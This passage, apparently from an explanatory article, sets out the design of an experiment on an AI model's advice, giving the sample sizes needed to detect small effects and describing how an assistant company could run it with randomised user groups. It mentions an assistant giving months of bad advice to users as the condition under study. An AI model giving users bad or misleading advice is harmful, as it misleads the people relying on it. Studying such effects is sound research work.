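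Such an experiment would need about 390 volunteers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2, the size that Ibrahim and colleagues found, and about 6,300 in each group for an effect of d = 0.05. Researchers would also have to choose topics on which months of bad advice would do little harm, such as how to improve a short story.

A company that runs an assistant could complete the first three steps more easily, because it already assigns users at random to different versions and collects their ratings. It would have to keep the groups separate for longer than in a normal product test, then show both groups the same answers.
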